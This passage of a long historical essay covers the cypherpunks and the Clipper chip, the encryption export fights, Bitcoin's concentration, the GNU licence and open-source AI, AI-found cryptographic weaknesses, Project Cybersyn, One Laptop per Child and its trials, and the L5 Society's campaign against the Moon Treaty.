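PGP came out more than a year before the cypherpunks first met, so they cannot take credit for it. Ramiro and de Queiroz describe it as an inspiration to the group. By Zimmermann's own account, civil liberties groups and industry, not PGP, defeated Biden's clause soon after the program's release.

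### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration also tried to build its values into a tool. On 16 April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a strong, secret NSA cipher but still let the police listen. Each chip had a unique key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other at the Treasury. At the start of every call, the chip sent out that call's temporary key, encrypted with a key the government knew, as Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. Police with legal authority could collect both halves and use them to decrypt the temporary key and then the call. Nobody had to buy the chip, but officials planned to order so many that it would become the standard.

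NIST invited comments and received 320, two of them favourable. Twenty-six large computer companies criticised the plan through their trade association, and over 50,000 people signed an electronic petition. The cypherpunks planned boycotts of AT&T, which had agreed to put the chip in a telephone. In February 1994 the government adopted the technology as a federal standard anyway. A month later a poll for CNN and *Time* found that 80 per cent of Americans opposed it.

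In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could use the strong cipher while blocking police access. The receiving chip checked the block of data containing the locked key with only a 16-bit checksum. A random forgery therefore had one chance in 65,536 of passing, and a computer could generate forgeries until one passed.

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the final blow to the Clipper chip. *A history of backdoors* (2015) quotes an objection from Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's general counsel, that nothing in Blaze's paper questioned the security the chip offered its users. That is correct, but the government preferred Clipper to other encryption because it gave the police access, and criminals could now switch that access off. The chip was already in trouble, since most computer companies did not want it and foreign customers had little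 reason to buy a telephone to which the US government held the key. Blaze subscribed to the cypherpunks' mailing list and had been to a meeting, but he did this work as a corporate researcher.

### Bernstein and the export rules

The administration next proposed that approved private agents hold the spare keys instead of the government. In return it offered software companies looser export rules. Until 1996 American law classed encryption as a munition, and in 1994 officials usually refused export licences for products with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key is 2⁸⁸ times harder to find by brute force than a 40-bit key. Companies had to make a weaker edition to sell abroad, and those that could not afford two editions sold the weak one at home as well.

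Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle both as a paper and as source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose founders included Gilmore and John Perry Barlow, who later wrote "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". Bernstein's lawyers argued that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and that the US Constitution does not let officials require a licence to speak. A federal judge accepted in 1996 that code was speech, and in May 1999 an appeals panel found for Bernstein by two votes to one. The full court set that decision aside to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

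The engineer Phil Karn fared worse with a similar argument. Officials let him export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* but not a disk containing the same code. A judge dismissed his claim in 1996.

On 16 September 1999, four months after the Bernstein panel's decision, the White House announced that it would lift almost all limits on retail encryption exports. Companies and privacy groups criticised the draft regulations, and the government loosened them before issuing the final version in January 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The new rules also freed published source code, such as PGP's, for export.

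### Who won the argument over encryption?

The timing suggests that the courts had some effect, but other pressures were building too. By then a bill to free encryption exports had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four proposed causes for the end of key escrow (the storing of spare keys for the government): public knowledge of cryptography, lawsuits, disagreement between the White House and Congress, and industry's fear of losing foreign sales. It finds that earlier writers did little to weigh these causes against one another. It cites one attempt, from 2003, which concluded that the White House withdrew Clipper because Congress would otherwise have stopped it. That explanation fits the later escrow plans better than Clipper itself, which was already failing a year before the bill was introduced.

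Industry has a strong claim to credit for the new export rules. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, trace them to "a protracted tug of war" between the government and the computer industry. Both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and they write that seven years of effort on the issue improved conditions for Sun's development and marketing. A 1998 forecast put the cost of export controls at $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. Another study found that more than 500 foreign companies, in nearly 70 countries, made or distributed encryption products.

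The security agencies also claimed a share of the credit. According to the journalist Rachel Chalmers, the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, said at the announcement that the agencies had written the first draft of the new strategy. This proves little, because officials who have lost an argument have reason to present the result as their own idea.

The cypherpunks were mostly American, yet the European Commission also rejected the American escrow proposals in 1997, partly because it thought online trade needed secure communications. The United States would therefore probably have freed commercial encryption within a few years even without the cypherpunks.

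It is less certain that encryption would have come without a back door. Companies wanted sales, and some would have accepted a compromise with the government. In 1996 Lotus Development exported its Notes software with 64-bit keys after agreeing to make 24 bits of each key available to the NSA. Academic cryptographers and civil liberties lawyers opposed any such arrangement. In 1997 almost a dozen experts, including Diffie, Rivest, Blaze and Gilmore, warned that any large key-recovery system would make everybody less secure. Activists and academics probably mattered most in keeping back doors out and in winning the exemption for free source code, which companies selling finished products did not much need. The cypherpunks contributed publicity to this alliance, along with several people who also belonged to the other groups.

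### Encryption without much privacy

Meredith Whittaker, president of Signal, the organisation behind an encrypted messaging app, argues in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024) that the victory brought people encryption but not privacy. She points out that in 1997 the Clinton administration endorsed advertising as the way to pay for internet services and set no limits on the data companies could collect. Companies then used encryption to protect card payments, while the large e-mail providers left PGP out of their standard service. Companies gathered more information about people than the government could legally have collected itself, and the government could ask them for it. Whittaker suspects that officials gave up control of encryption partly for this reason, but says she has no hard proof.

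Whittaker blames campaigners for treating the state as the only threat, which is unfair to some of them. Hughes wrote in 1993 that nobody should expect corporations to grant privacy out of kindness, and the cryptographer David Chaum, whose work inspired the cypherpunks, had warned in 1985 of a "dossier society" built from records of ordinary purchases. But the tools that spread did not address that danger. Freeing encryption also probably did not cause the growth of advertising based on personal data. Encryption made online shopping safer, but companies could have tracked readers without it. Whittaker accepts that a world of government-approved encryption with back doors would have been worse.

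Messaging apps later spread encryption far more widely than PGP had. A PGP user had to create keys, look after them and persuade friends to do the same, so few people bothered. In 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the receiver hold the keys, for more than a billion people. Users did not have to do anything, and many probably never noticed. WhatsApp used a protocol developed by Signal's founders, who shared many of the cypherpunks' aims. Whittaker also credits Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, which made technology companies anxious to regain their customers' trust.

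The company still decided whether to turn on encryption. In 2022 Meta, which owns WhatsApp and Facebook, gave police in Nebraska the unencrypted Facebook messages of Jessica Burgess, who had helped her daughter end a pregnancy. The messages were key evidence against both of them, and Burgess went to prison. If Meta had already encrypted Facebook Messenger, as it had WhatsApp, it could not have handed over the text. Meta has since encrypted Messenger, and in February 2024 Nevada's attorney general asked a court to stop it from offering the feature to children. The court refused to issue an immediate order, but the case continued.

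### Bitcoin

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, distinguishes "pragmatic crypto", which preserves the privacy people had before computers, from "cypherpunk crypto", which is meant to rearrange economic and political power. Messaging apps are examples of pragmatic crypto. Bitcoin is the most ambitious attempt to build what May had in mind. Its inventor published the design in 2008 under the name Satoshi Nakamoto, and drew on earlier proposals by Adam Back and Wei Dai, both cypherpunks.

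Bitcoin lets strangers pay each other without a bank. An owner uses a private key to sign a payment, then broadcasts the payment. Computers known as miners gather payments into a block and race to solve a puzzle that can be solved only by trial and error. About every ten minutes, one of them succeeds, adds its block to a public ledger and receives new coins. To rewrite the ledger reliably, someone would need more computing power than all the other miners combined.

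Bitcoin's design does not stop miners from combining. The network adds a block about every ten minutes, so a miner with one-millionth of its computing power would wait about nineteen years, on average, to win one. Most small miners therefore join a pool, which splits the winnings among its members, and the pool's operator usually chooses which payments go into a block. One pool, GHash.IO, briefly had more than half of the network's power in 2014. In 2024 and 2025 two pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, together found roughly half of all blocks. These figures overstate the operators' power a little, since miners can change pools in minutes, as many did when GHash.IO grew too large.

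Ownership has also become concentrated in practice. Many people buy coins through an exchange and leave them there, so the exchange holds the private keys. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange, handled most of the world's Bitcoin trades before it collapsed in 2014 and lost hundreds of thousands of coins. In 2025 the largest exchange, Binance, handled roughly a third of spot cryptocurrency trading on centralised exchanges. Large exchanges check their customers' identities and in many countries report to tax authorities. Once investigators have a name, they can follow that person's payments through the public ledger, which they cannot do with cash.

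### How the GNU licence keeps code open

Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, announced in 1983 that he would write a complete free operating system called GNU. He thought it wrong for companies to stop people from studying, changing and sharing software. If he simply gave his code away, however, a company could improve it, keep the improvements secret and sell the result. The GNU General Public License, first published in 1989, uses copyright law to prevent this:

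1. Whoever writes a program owns the copyright automatically, and nobody else may copy or distribute it without permission.
2. The licence gives everybody that permission in advance, including permission to alter the program and to charge for copies.
3. In return, anyone who distributes the program, or a new program built from it, must offer the source code and pass everything on under the same licence.
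4. A distributor who breaks this condition loses the permission and becomes an ordinary copyright infringer, whom the author can sue.

Companies have to comply with the licence whether or not they share Stallman's ethics. In 2003 programmers noticed that Linksys was selling a home router that ran on code under this licence without offering the source. The company published the code under pressure, and volunteers used it to write their own router software.

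That code included Linux, which Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, had begun in 1991 and placed under the GNU licence the next year. Linux is the kernel of an operating system, the part that controls the hardware, and it was the main piece Stallman's project still lacked. It cost nothing and ran on cheap personal computers. A lawsuit by a subsidiary of AT&T held back its nearest free rival, Berkeley's version of Unix, from 1992 to 1994. Later IBM and other large companies invested in Linux, partly because the licence stopped any of them from making the shared code proprietary. But the Apache web server spread just as widely in the 1990s under a licence with no such condition. The GNU licence probably had more effect on how much code companies gave back than on whether they used free software. Today Linux runs most of the world's smartphones, through Android, and all of its 500 fastest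 supercomputers.

The licence's main condition applies only to people who distribute copies. A company might improve a free photo editor and run it on its own servers. Its customers upload pictures and get edited ones back, but they never receive a copy of the program, so the company doesn't have to give them its code. In 2007 the Free Software Foundation, which Stallman started, published a licence that also gives people who use a program over a network the right to its source code. Many companies avoid software under that licence. Even where it applies, customers cannot change the copy on the company's server, and the company still holds their pictures.

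In this case, companies at the layer above did gain power, and free software helped them, because Google and Amazon could fill data centres with Linux machines without paying a fee for each one. Without Linux, they would probably have used Berkeley's Unix and grown large anyway. The proposition about layers is easy to confirm, because some company has power somewhere in almost every technology. It is more useful when it specifies where control will move next, as it does for servers and exchanges. The outcome is not inevitable, since Signal runs a messaging service as a non-profit and keeps very little data about its users.

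### What "open source" means for an AI model

People disagree about what counts as the source of an AI model. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a training program sets by processing large amounts of text or images. Someone with only the weights can run the model and train it further, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or see what data went into it.

The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained a widely accepted definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully share. Supporters say a stricter rule would exclude models trained on medical records or copyrighted text and leave very few open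 models. Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, reply that without the data nobody can study or correct a model the way Stallman's licence lets people study and correct a program.

Meta wanted a looser standard of open source. It called its Llama models open source, although the licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and the Open Source Initiative rejected the label. The label also has legal value, because the European Union's AI Act exempts some free and open-source models from certain duties.

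Meeting even the strictest definition of open-source AI would not give people the computers they need to train a large model. Whittaker argues that the AI boom began when researchers combined techniques from the 1980s with large amounts of data and computing power, which a few advertising companies already had. Publishing a model's weights and data lets many more people use and study it, but those companies still have most of the computing power.

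### How long does mathematical protection last?

Gilmore preferred mathematics to laws because governments cannot repeal mathematics. Some encryption is provably secure. If two people scramble a message with a random key as long as the message, and never use that key again, nobody without the key can read it, however powerful their computer. But the two people have to share the key beforehand, a requirement that Diffie and Hellman set out to remove. Public-key encryption instead rests on conjectures that certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, are too hard to solve in practice. The evidence for these conjectures is that many able people have tried to find fast solutions and failed.

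That evidence weakened on 5 December 2026, when the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) jointly reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", but named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also said that there was no immediate threat to the public, and that NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics without these weaknesses. They urged a faster move to those standards, so the affected algorithms are probably among the older public-key methods that the standards replace.

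Gilmore's word "guarantee" was therefore too strong, at least for the affected methods. Encryption as a whole is less threatened, because an attack that exploits a weakness may still require a great deal of computation, and replacements already exist. But the replacements also rest on conjectures, and cryptographers have had less time to attack them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how researchers using an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers. No production systems were affected.

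Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at such attacks, since the world was changing its algorithms anyway. His exceptions were that AI might defeat all the hard problems, or that we might live in "Minicrypt", theorists' name for a world where ordinary encryption works but public-key encryption is impossible. People who had already exchanged keys could still keep secrets there, but May's anonymous strangers would have no secure way to begin trading.

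New algorithms cannot protect old messages. Anyone who recorded encrypted traffic years ago can decrypt it once an attack becomes practical.

The repair also depends on institutions that many cypherpunks had hoped to do without. NIST wrote the new standards, and the NSA has advised organisations on switching to them. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. Keeping the methods secret gives defenders time, but the public then has to trust the few companies and governments that know where the weaknesses lie.

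Dispersed systems are harder to repair. Anthropic and OpenAI can order their own engineers to finish switching by the first half of 2027, but nobody can give that order for Bitcoin, which also relies on older public-key signatures. To replace those signatures, Bitcoin's programmers would have to agree on a new scheme, miners and exchanges would have to adopt it, and millions of owners would have to move their coins. Hughes was right that widely copied software is difficult to destroy, but this applies to bad software too. In March 2015, fifteen years after the United States dropped its export limits, researchers found that attackers could make many Android and Apple devices fall back on weak keys from the era of those limits, which by then took only hours to crack.

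## Designing for imagined users: Project Cybersyn and One Laptop per Child

Linus Torvalds and many other free-software programmers wrote tools that they wanted to use. The designers of Project Cybersyn, a computer system for managing Chile's state-owned industry, knew much less about the lives of the people they were designing for. So did the designers of One Laptop per Child, a programme to give schoolchildren in poor countries their own computers. Designers in that position rely on an *imagined user*, a picture of somebody's skills, wishes and circumstances that guides what they build.

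Cybersyn was a government project built on one consultant's vision, and One Laptop per Child was a non-profit organisation with a following among programmers and educators, so neither was a typical movement. But in both projects the vision governed the design of the technology, which few techno-utopian movements achieve. The factory workers and schoolchildren mostly did not behave as the designers had expected.

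### Stafford Beer's model

Salvador Allende won Chile's presidency in 1970 with a promise to reach socialism by constitutional means. By the end of 1971, his government had taken control of more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of the country's twenty largest companies, according to Jacobin's *The Cybersyn Revolution* (2015). The government had little experience running them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at Corfo, the state development corporation, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, for advice. Beer applied cybernetics, the study of how machines and animals regulate themselves through feedback, to companies. He arrived in Chile in November 1971.

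Beer started from variety, the cyberneticians' term for the number of states a system can be in. A factory with ten indicators, each either normal or abnormal, can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A hundred such factories together can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with more than 300 digits. According to a law formulated by the cybernetician Ross Ashby, a controller needs as much variety as the system it controls, so no ministry could direct a hundred factories in detail. Beer concluded that each factory should handle its own problems and pass up only those it could not solve.

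Beer worked this out as a five-level structure modelled on the human nervous system. In a state company, the plants were level one. Level two carried figures about their work to one another and up to level three, the managers who kept the plants running together day to day. Level four planned for the future, and level five set the company's direction. The top two levels intervened in production only if level three failed to fix a serious problem in time. Beer believed that the same five levels existed inside every plant, company and nation. The historian Eden Medina (2014), in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*, describes how he explained the model to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist. Allende leaned back and said, "At last, the people," when Beer reached the nation's fifth level, which Beer had reserved for the president.

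### The four parts of Cybersyn

Chile had about fifty computers, and the project could use only one, so the factories would send their figures to Santiago by telex, a network of machines that transmit typed messages. The previous government had bought 400 telex machines and left them in storage, as Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn*. Each factory was to report ten to twelve figures a day, including its use of energy and raw materials and the share of workers absent, which the team treated as a measure of "social unease".

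The statistical software, Cyberstride, looked for significant changes in the figures it received. Suppose a cement works usually made 100 tonnes a day and one day reported 80. A machine might have broken down for a few hours, output might have dropped to a new level, or a long decline might have begun. Cyberstride gave each explanation a probability and revised it as new figures came in. If the next reports were 99 and 101, the drop was a passing fault. If they were 75 and 70, it was probably a decline, and the software raised an alarm.

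At first only the factory's own manager was supposed to receive the alarm. If he didn't solve the problem within a set time, the alarm went to the committee for his industry, and then to Corfo. Beer called choosing this time limit "designing freedom", since a longer limit gave the factory more independence.

A third part, an economic simulator, would have let officials test policies on a model of the economy, but it never got past the experimental stage. The fourth was the operations room, and photographs of it later made Cybersyn famous. It had seven chairs in a circle, an odd number so that votes could not tie. It had no table because the designers thought tables encouraged people to shuffle papers. Graphic designers drew every chart by hand, and projectors showed the charts as slides on screens that were not connected to the computer.

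### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against Allende, and shopkeepers, bank employees and professional associations joined them. The strike grew to include some 40,000 truck drivers. Flores set up command centres for transport, industry, energy and other sectors and linked them by telex. The network carried roughly 2,000 messages a day about blocked roads, fuel shortages and available trucks. An energy official at Corfo told Medina that the network had let the government coordinate the 200 trucks whose drivers remained loyal.

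Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who discusses her work in *Project Cybersyn* (2022), points out that the government used neither Cyberstride nor the operations room during the strike, and thinks telegrams would have worked as well. The strike ended when Allende brought senior officers into his cabinet. The telex network had probably given him more time and a better bargaining position. Cybersyn deserves some credit for that, because many of the telex machines would probably have stayed in storage without it, but Beer's theory deserves very little.

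### How far did workers take part?

Beer wanted workers, rather than managers or officials, to control Cybersyn. He proposed that they build the models of their own factories, reasoning that nobody knew a plant better than a man who had spent his life in it. The project's engineers had explicit instructions to work with committees of workers. Medina found from interviews and the project's letters that the engineers often talked down to the workers, or ignored them and dealt with the managers. The engineers also played down the project's politics to avoid disputes, and most workers never learned about the system.

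Medina's book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) adds that the engineers studied factories with techniques resembling Taylorism, a method of timing and measuring each task that had given managers more control over labour. A system meant to give workers power could therefore have built the managers' view of the factory into its software.

At least one factory was a partial exception. At Mademsa, a maker of electrical equipment, the government-appointed manager said employees had used the production figures to argue for bonuses. When he left, the factory stopped work on Cybersyn.

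The designers of the operations room gave its chairs large buttons instead of keyboards because they expected the users to be factory workers, who had never learned to type, and senior officials, who couldn't type because they had secretaries. Beer wrote that a keyboard would "insinuate a girl between themselves and the machinery", and he liked that a man could thump a button to make a point. The design left out women and clerical workers, including the people in Chile most used to keyboards. Workers' committees never used the room either, because it never went into regular operation.

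### What the coup ended, and what was already failing

The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973. Officers tried to understand Cybersyn, gave up, and dismantled the operations room. Because the coup ended the project, people can easily assume that it would otherwise have worked.

Some of Cybersyn's faults might have disappeared with time. The computer was slow and overbooked, and at one stage the team waited more than 48 hours for results, but more computing power would have shortened the delays. Even with them, the government was getting daily reports by 1973 based on figures a few days old, whereas its earlier economic statistics had taken six months. By May of that year, about 27 per cent of the nationalised industries, which earned half of the sector's revenue, had joined the system to some extent. The team had also prepared courses to teach workers to use it, but the coup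 came before anyone could see their results.

Other faults had little to do with the coup. The delay meant to protect the factories did not work as Beer intended, because when Cyberstride found a problem, staff alerted the factory, Corfo's telex room and the project's director at the same time. The project's leaders had no authority to make factories take part, and many managers did not see why they should. One engineer wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea. They accepted Cybersyn as a tool for traditional management. The figures also left out much of what was going wrong in Chile, including inflation, hoarding and political violence. Flores, who became economy minister after the strike, decided that the system could do little about these problems.

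Shalizi thinks a finished Cybersyn would have been an early "dashboard", a display of performance figures with alerts. This seems right, and anyone with access to a dashboard can use it. In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build similar systems, to his dismay. *The Political Sins of Cybernetics* (Figueroa, 2023) reviews a podcast by the writer Evgeny Morozov that likens Cybersyn's architecture to that of Operation Condor, the South American dictatorships' joint campaign against their opponents. Figueroa concludes that the same technology can serve completely different political goals. Beer had tried to prevent this, but most of his safeguards were rules about who should act and when, which any later government could have dropped.

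### The self-teaching child

Nicholas Negroponte of MIT's Media Lab announced One Laptop per Child in 2005. He hoped to get inexpensive laptops to tens or even hundreds of millions of children, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Selling a Charismatic Technology*. The idea came from his colleague Seymour Papert, who had helped develop LOGO, a programming language for children. Papert had argued since the 1960s that children learn mathematics best by exploring and building things on a computer, an approach he called constructionism.

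Morgan Ames, a Berkeley researcher who wrote a book about the programme, argues that its designers imagined a "technically precocious boy" as the user. In Henry Jenkins' *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'* (2019), she describes contributors comparing the laptop with the Commodore and Apple computers of their own childhoods. She found that people who say they taught themselves to program usually had a parent or someone else who bought the machine and helped when it went wrong, and that most of their classmates had not cared about computers at all. When Ames raised this with friends who worked on the programme, they often replied that the old machines had appealed only to some children but this one would appeal to many more.

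This imagined child influenced nearly every part of the programme. The laptop, called the XO, ran free software that included several programming environments, and a mesh network was meant to let the machines connect directly to one another. The organisation supplied only 1 per cent extra laptops because it expected children to do repairs. Papert had said that an eight-year-old could handle 90 per cent of technical support and a twelve-year-old all of it.

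Teachers had a much smaller place in the plan. Negroponte often said in his talks, "We have to leverage kids as the agents of change," and he once claimed that most teachers were drunk or absent. Papert was kinder about them, and local organisations did run training sessions. In Peru, which bought more laptops than any other country, the official who ran the programme later said the ministry had known from the start that it could not improve the teachers.

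Negroponte also assumed that schools had money they could redirect. A $100 laptop that lasted five years would cost $20 a year, which he said was what countries such as Brazil and China already spent on each pupil's textbooks. But the XO cost nearly $200, or $40 a year. In Paraguay, Ames found only one school that consistently used textbooks, and a church in Texas had paid for them.

### What children did with the laptops in Paraguay

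Ames spent about half a year in Paraguay in 2010 studying Paraguay Educa, a local organisation that was distributing 9,000 laptops, according to the Connected Learning Alliance (2013). Only about a third of the pupils used their laptops much, mostly to play small games, watch videos and listen to music. More than half preferred spending time with friends or family. The batteries drained too fast to support the mesh network, and an update removed it.

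Negroponte liked to throw an XO across the stage and then switch it on. But just over a year after children in Paraguay received their laptops, 15 per cent had stopped working, and at least another 15 per cent had missing keys, dead pixels or similar faults. Children could not fix most of these problems, and spare parts ran short. One participant told Ames that at most 40 per cent of the machines were usable by 2013, and children rarely used most of those.

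Some teachers were enthusiastic, but they had to cope with slow networks, missing programs and classrooms that originally had no sockets, and nearly all eventually gave up.

A few children did learn to program or took up photography. In her conversation with Jenkins, Ames says that every one of them had been encouraged by a parent or other carer, usually a mother or an aunt. Many, she adds, already had a computer at home. So these children were closer than their classmates to the child the designers had imagined, but even they had needed an adult's help.

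A group of Latin American educators and scholars has objected that Ames generalises from one pilot project and treats local supporters of constructionism as easy to manipulate. One project cannot show what happened elsewhere. Peru provides better evidence because its government randomly chose which schools would get the laptops.

### The trials in Peru

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017) compared two groups of rural primary schools, 318 in total, after 15 months. The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and children used them more at school and at home. Test scores in mathematics and language did not improve. There was some evidence of better general cognitive skills, but it was inconclusive.

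Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, tested whether schools needed more time to learn how to use the machines, using a separate group of 531 schools and about ten years of data. An earlier version of the study, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), describes the design in detail. A lottery assigned 296 schools to receive laptops from 2009 and 235 to go without. Because assignment was random, any later difference between the two groups should come from the programme.

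The table gives score differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.05 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

| Outcome | Laptop schools compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and reading, second grade | No significant difference; gains above 0.05 in mathematics and 0.03 in reading are very unlikely |
| Pupils moving up a grade each year | 1 percentage point fewer |
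| Finishing school or entering university | No significant difference |
| Skill in using the XO | 0.40 higher |
| Verbal fluency | 0.19 higher, on the edge of statistical significance |
| Abstract reasoning; processing speed and working memory | No significant difference |

Children learned to use the XO but gained little else. Some comparison schools later received laptops, which could have hidden an effect. But *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), by the same team, reports that the results also hold for the early years, when the gap in access was widest.

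### Would more involved teachers have helped?

Warschauer and Ames argued that the poorest countries would do better to build schools, train teachers and buy books, and that richer countries could benefit from laptops only if they also paid for training and infrastructure. The results from Peru are consistent with their argument. Teachers there were supposed to take a 40-hour course, but in 2013 only about 63 per cent of those in laptop schools reported any training, compared with 28 per cent in other schools. The teachers in laptop schools had no better digital skills than the others, and used computers in class for less than one extra hour a week.

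But the trial compared laptops with no laptops, so it did not test whether teachers' involvement made a difference. The laptops also lacked internet access, which may be part of the explanation. Cueto and colleagues cite a non-randomised study of Peruvian schools in which scores had risen by 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations five years after a school went online.

Three randomised trials of AI tutors offer a rough comparison. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. That would take a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with an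 AI tutor added. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy alone. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at a US university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

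Teacher involvement can plausibly explain whether students use a tool at all. The tutor in Tennessee was available but mostly unused, like many of the laptops in Paraguay, whereas in Sierra Leone teachers made the tutor part of the lesson. Teacher involvement doesn't easily explain why grades fell in the university courses, which had instructors. Students there may have let the tutor do work that they would have learned from doing themselves. In Sierra Leone, even with teachers in charge, the stronger students gained most, though they probably needed the tutor least.

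The three trials also differ in country, age group, subject and software, so teachers may not explain the difference in results. Eight weeks is a short time, and the gain may fade. Cueto and colleagues summarise earlier research in which technology often raised scores through after-school programmes. These programmes added teaching time, which may have mattered more than the software or the teacher. A better test would give every school the same tutoring software and choose by lottery which teachers lead its use.

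### Did the programme create the market for cheap laptops?

Defenders of One Laptop per Child sometimes say that it succeeded indirectly, by showing the computer industry that people wanted small, cheap laptops. The timing makes this plausible. Intel showed a low-cost classroom laptop in 2006, the year after Negroponte's announcement, probably partly in response. In October 2007 the Taiwanese company Asus began selling the Eee PC, the first successful "netbook", and manufacturers sold tens of millions of netbooks over the next few years.

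One Laptop per Child may well have brought netbooks forward by a year or two, but they would probably have appeared without it, because screens, memory and processors were getting cheaper and manufacturers were looking for new products. Many netbook buyers were adults in rich countries who wanted a light second computer, and most were not the children Negroponte had in mind.

Even if the programme deserved all the credit for cheap laptops, that would not support its claim about education. Defending it on those grounds assumes that price is the main obstacle to children's learning, but in the Peruvian trials the government paid for the laptops and the children's test scores did not improve.

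## Influence through law: the Moon Treaty and the early internet

Teachers and factory managers could ignore a laptop or a computer network that did not suit them, but a law is harder to ignore. A movement that changes a law can therefore affect many people who have never heard of the movement. It can block a proposed rule or write a new one. Blocking is usually easier, because a new rule has to get through every stage and its opponents need to stop it only once.

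The L5 Society, a space-settlement group from Tucson, helped keep the United States from signing the Moon Treaty, but within a year it failed to win $5.5 million for research it badly wanted.

### What the Moon Treaty said

Gerard O'Neill planned to build his space colonies from material mined on the Moon, because lifting millions of tonnes from the Earth would have cost far too much. The Moon's gravity is six times weaker, and an electromagnetic launcher would fling the material into space. The colonists would earn their living by building enormous solar power satellites, which would collect sunlight in orbit and beam the energy to the Earth as microwaves. The plan therefore depended on the rules for lunar mining.

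The United States proposed a treaty on the Moon in 1966, as Mayer recounts in *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later* (2022). A United Nations committee finished the text in 1979. Article 11 called the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind", and other articles extended the treaty to the planets and asteroids. No country, company or person could own the ground or the minerals still in it. When mining was about to become feasible, the member countries would set up an international regime to govern it. One of the regime's main purposes would be an "equitable sharing" of the benefits, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon.

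Diplomats had already used the phrase "common heritage" for the deep seabed, where mining companies hoped to collect lumps of manganese, nickel and cobalt. The negotiators of the Law of the Sea Treaty were turning the phrase into a Seabed Authority, which would decide who could mine and how much, and would have an assembly in which every country had one vote. Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer who had negotiated over the seabed for the US government, warned a House subcommittee on behalf of the L5 Society that this was the "roadmap" to what the same words would mean on the Moon (Ratiner, 1979, *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*).

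The State Department's legal adviser, Roberts Owen, defended the treaty in July 1980 at hearings of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, published as *The Moon Treaty* (1980). He said the drafters had added a clause to give the phrase "common heritage of mankind" its own meaning in this treaty. He also said that the conference to set up a mining regime was fifteen to thirty years away, and that a country that disliked the result could refuse to join. Until then, he argued, American companies would keep their legal right to exploit the Moon.

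Owen was probably right about the law. Ratiner had a better point about money, since few investors would pay for a mine if a future conference might rewrite the terms. But few would have paid for one even without the treaty. The head of NASA testified that lunar mining was technically possible but far too expensive, and described his own attitude to the treaty as "massive indifference".

### The campaign of 1979 and 1980

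*Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud, 1986) gives the fullest account of the campaign. The society had about 3,000 members at the time, although Ratiner told Congress 3,500 and Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* gave 4,000. Its leaders had read the draft treaty in spring 1978 and disliked it. They decided to fight it when the UN committee sent the text to the General Assembly in July 1979.

Their objections went beyond mining. Keith Henson, one of the founders, wrote that "the space colonists went to war with the United Nations of Earth" and complained that the treaty gave people in space no civil rights and let governments search their homes without a warrant. The Space Review's *Beyond UNISPACE* has since argued that a further agreement under the treaty could have permitted private settlements and protected individual rights. Nobody had drafted such an agreement in 1979, and the society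 did not want to rely on one.

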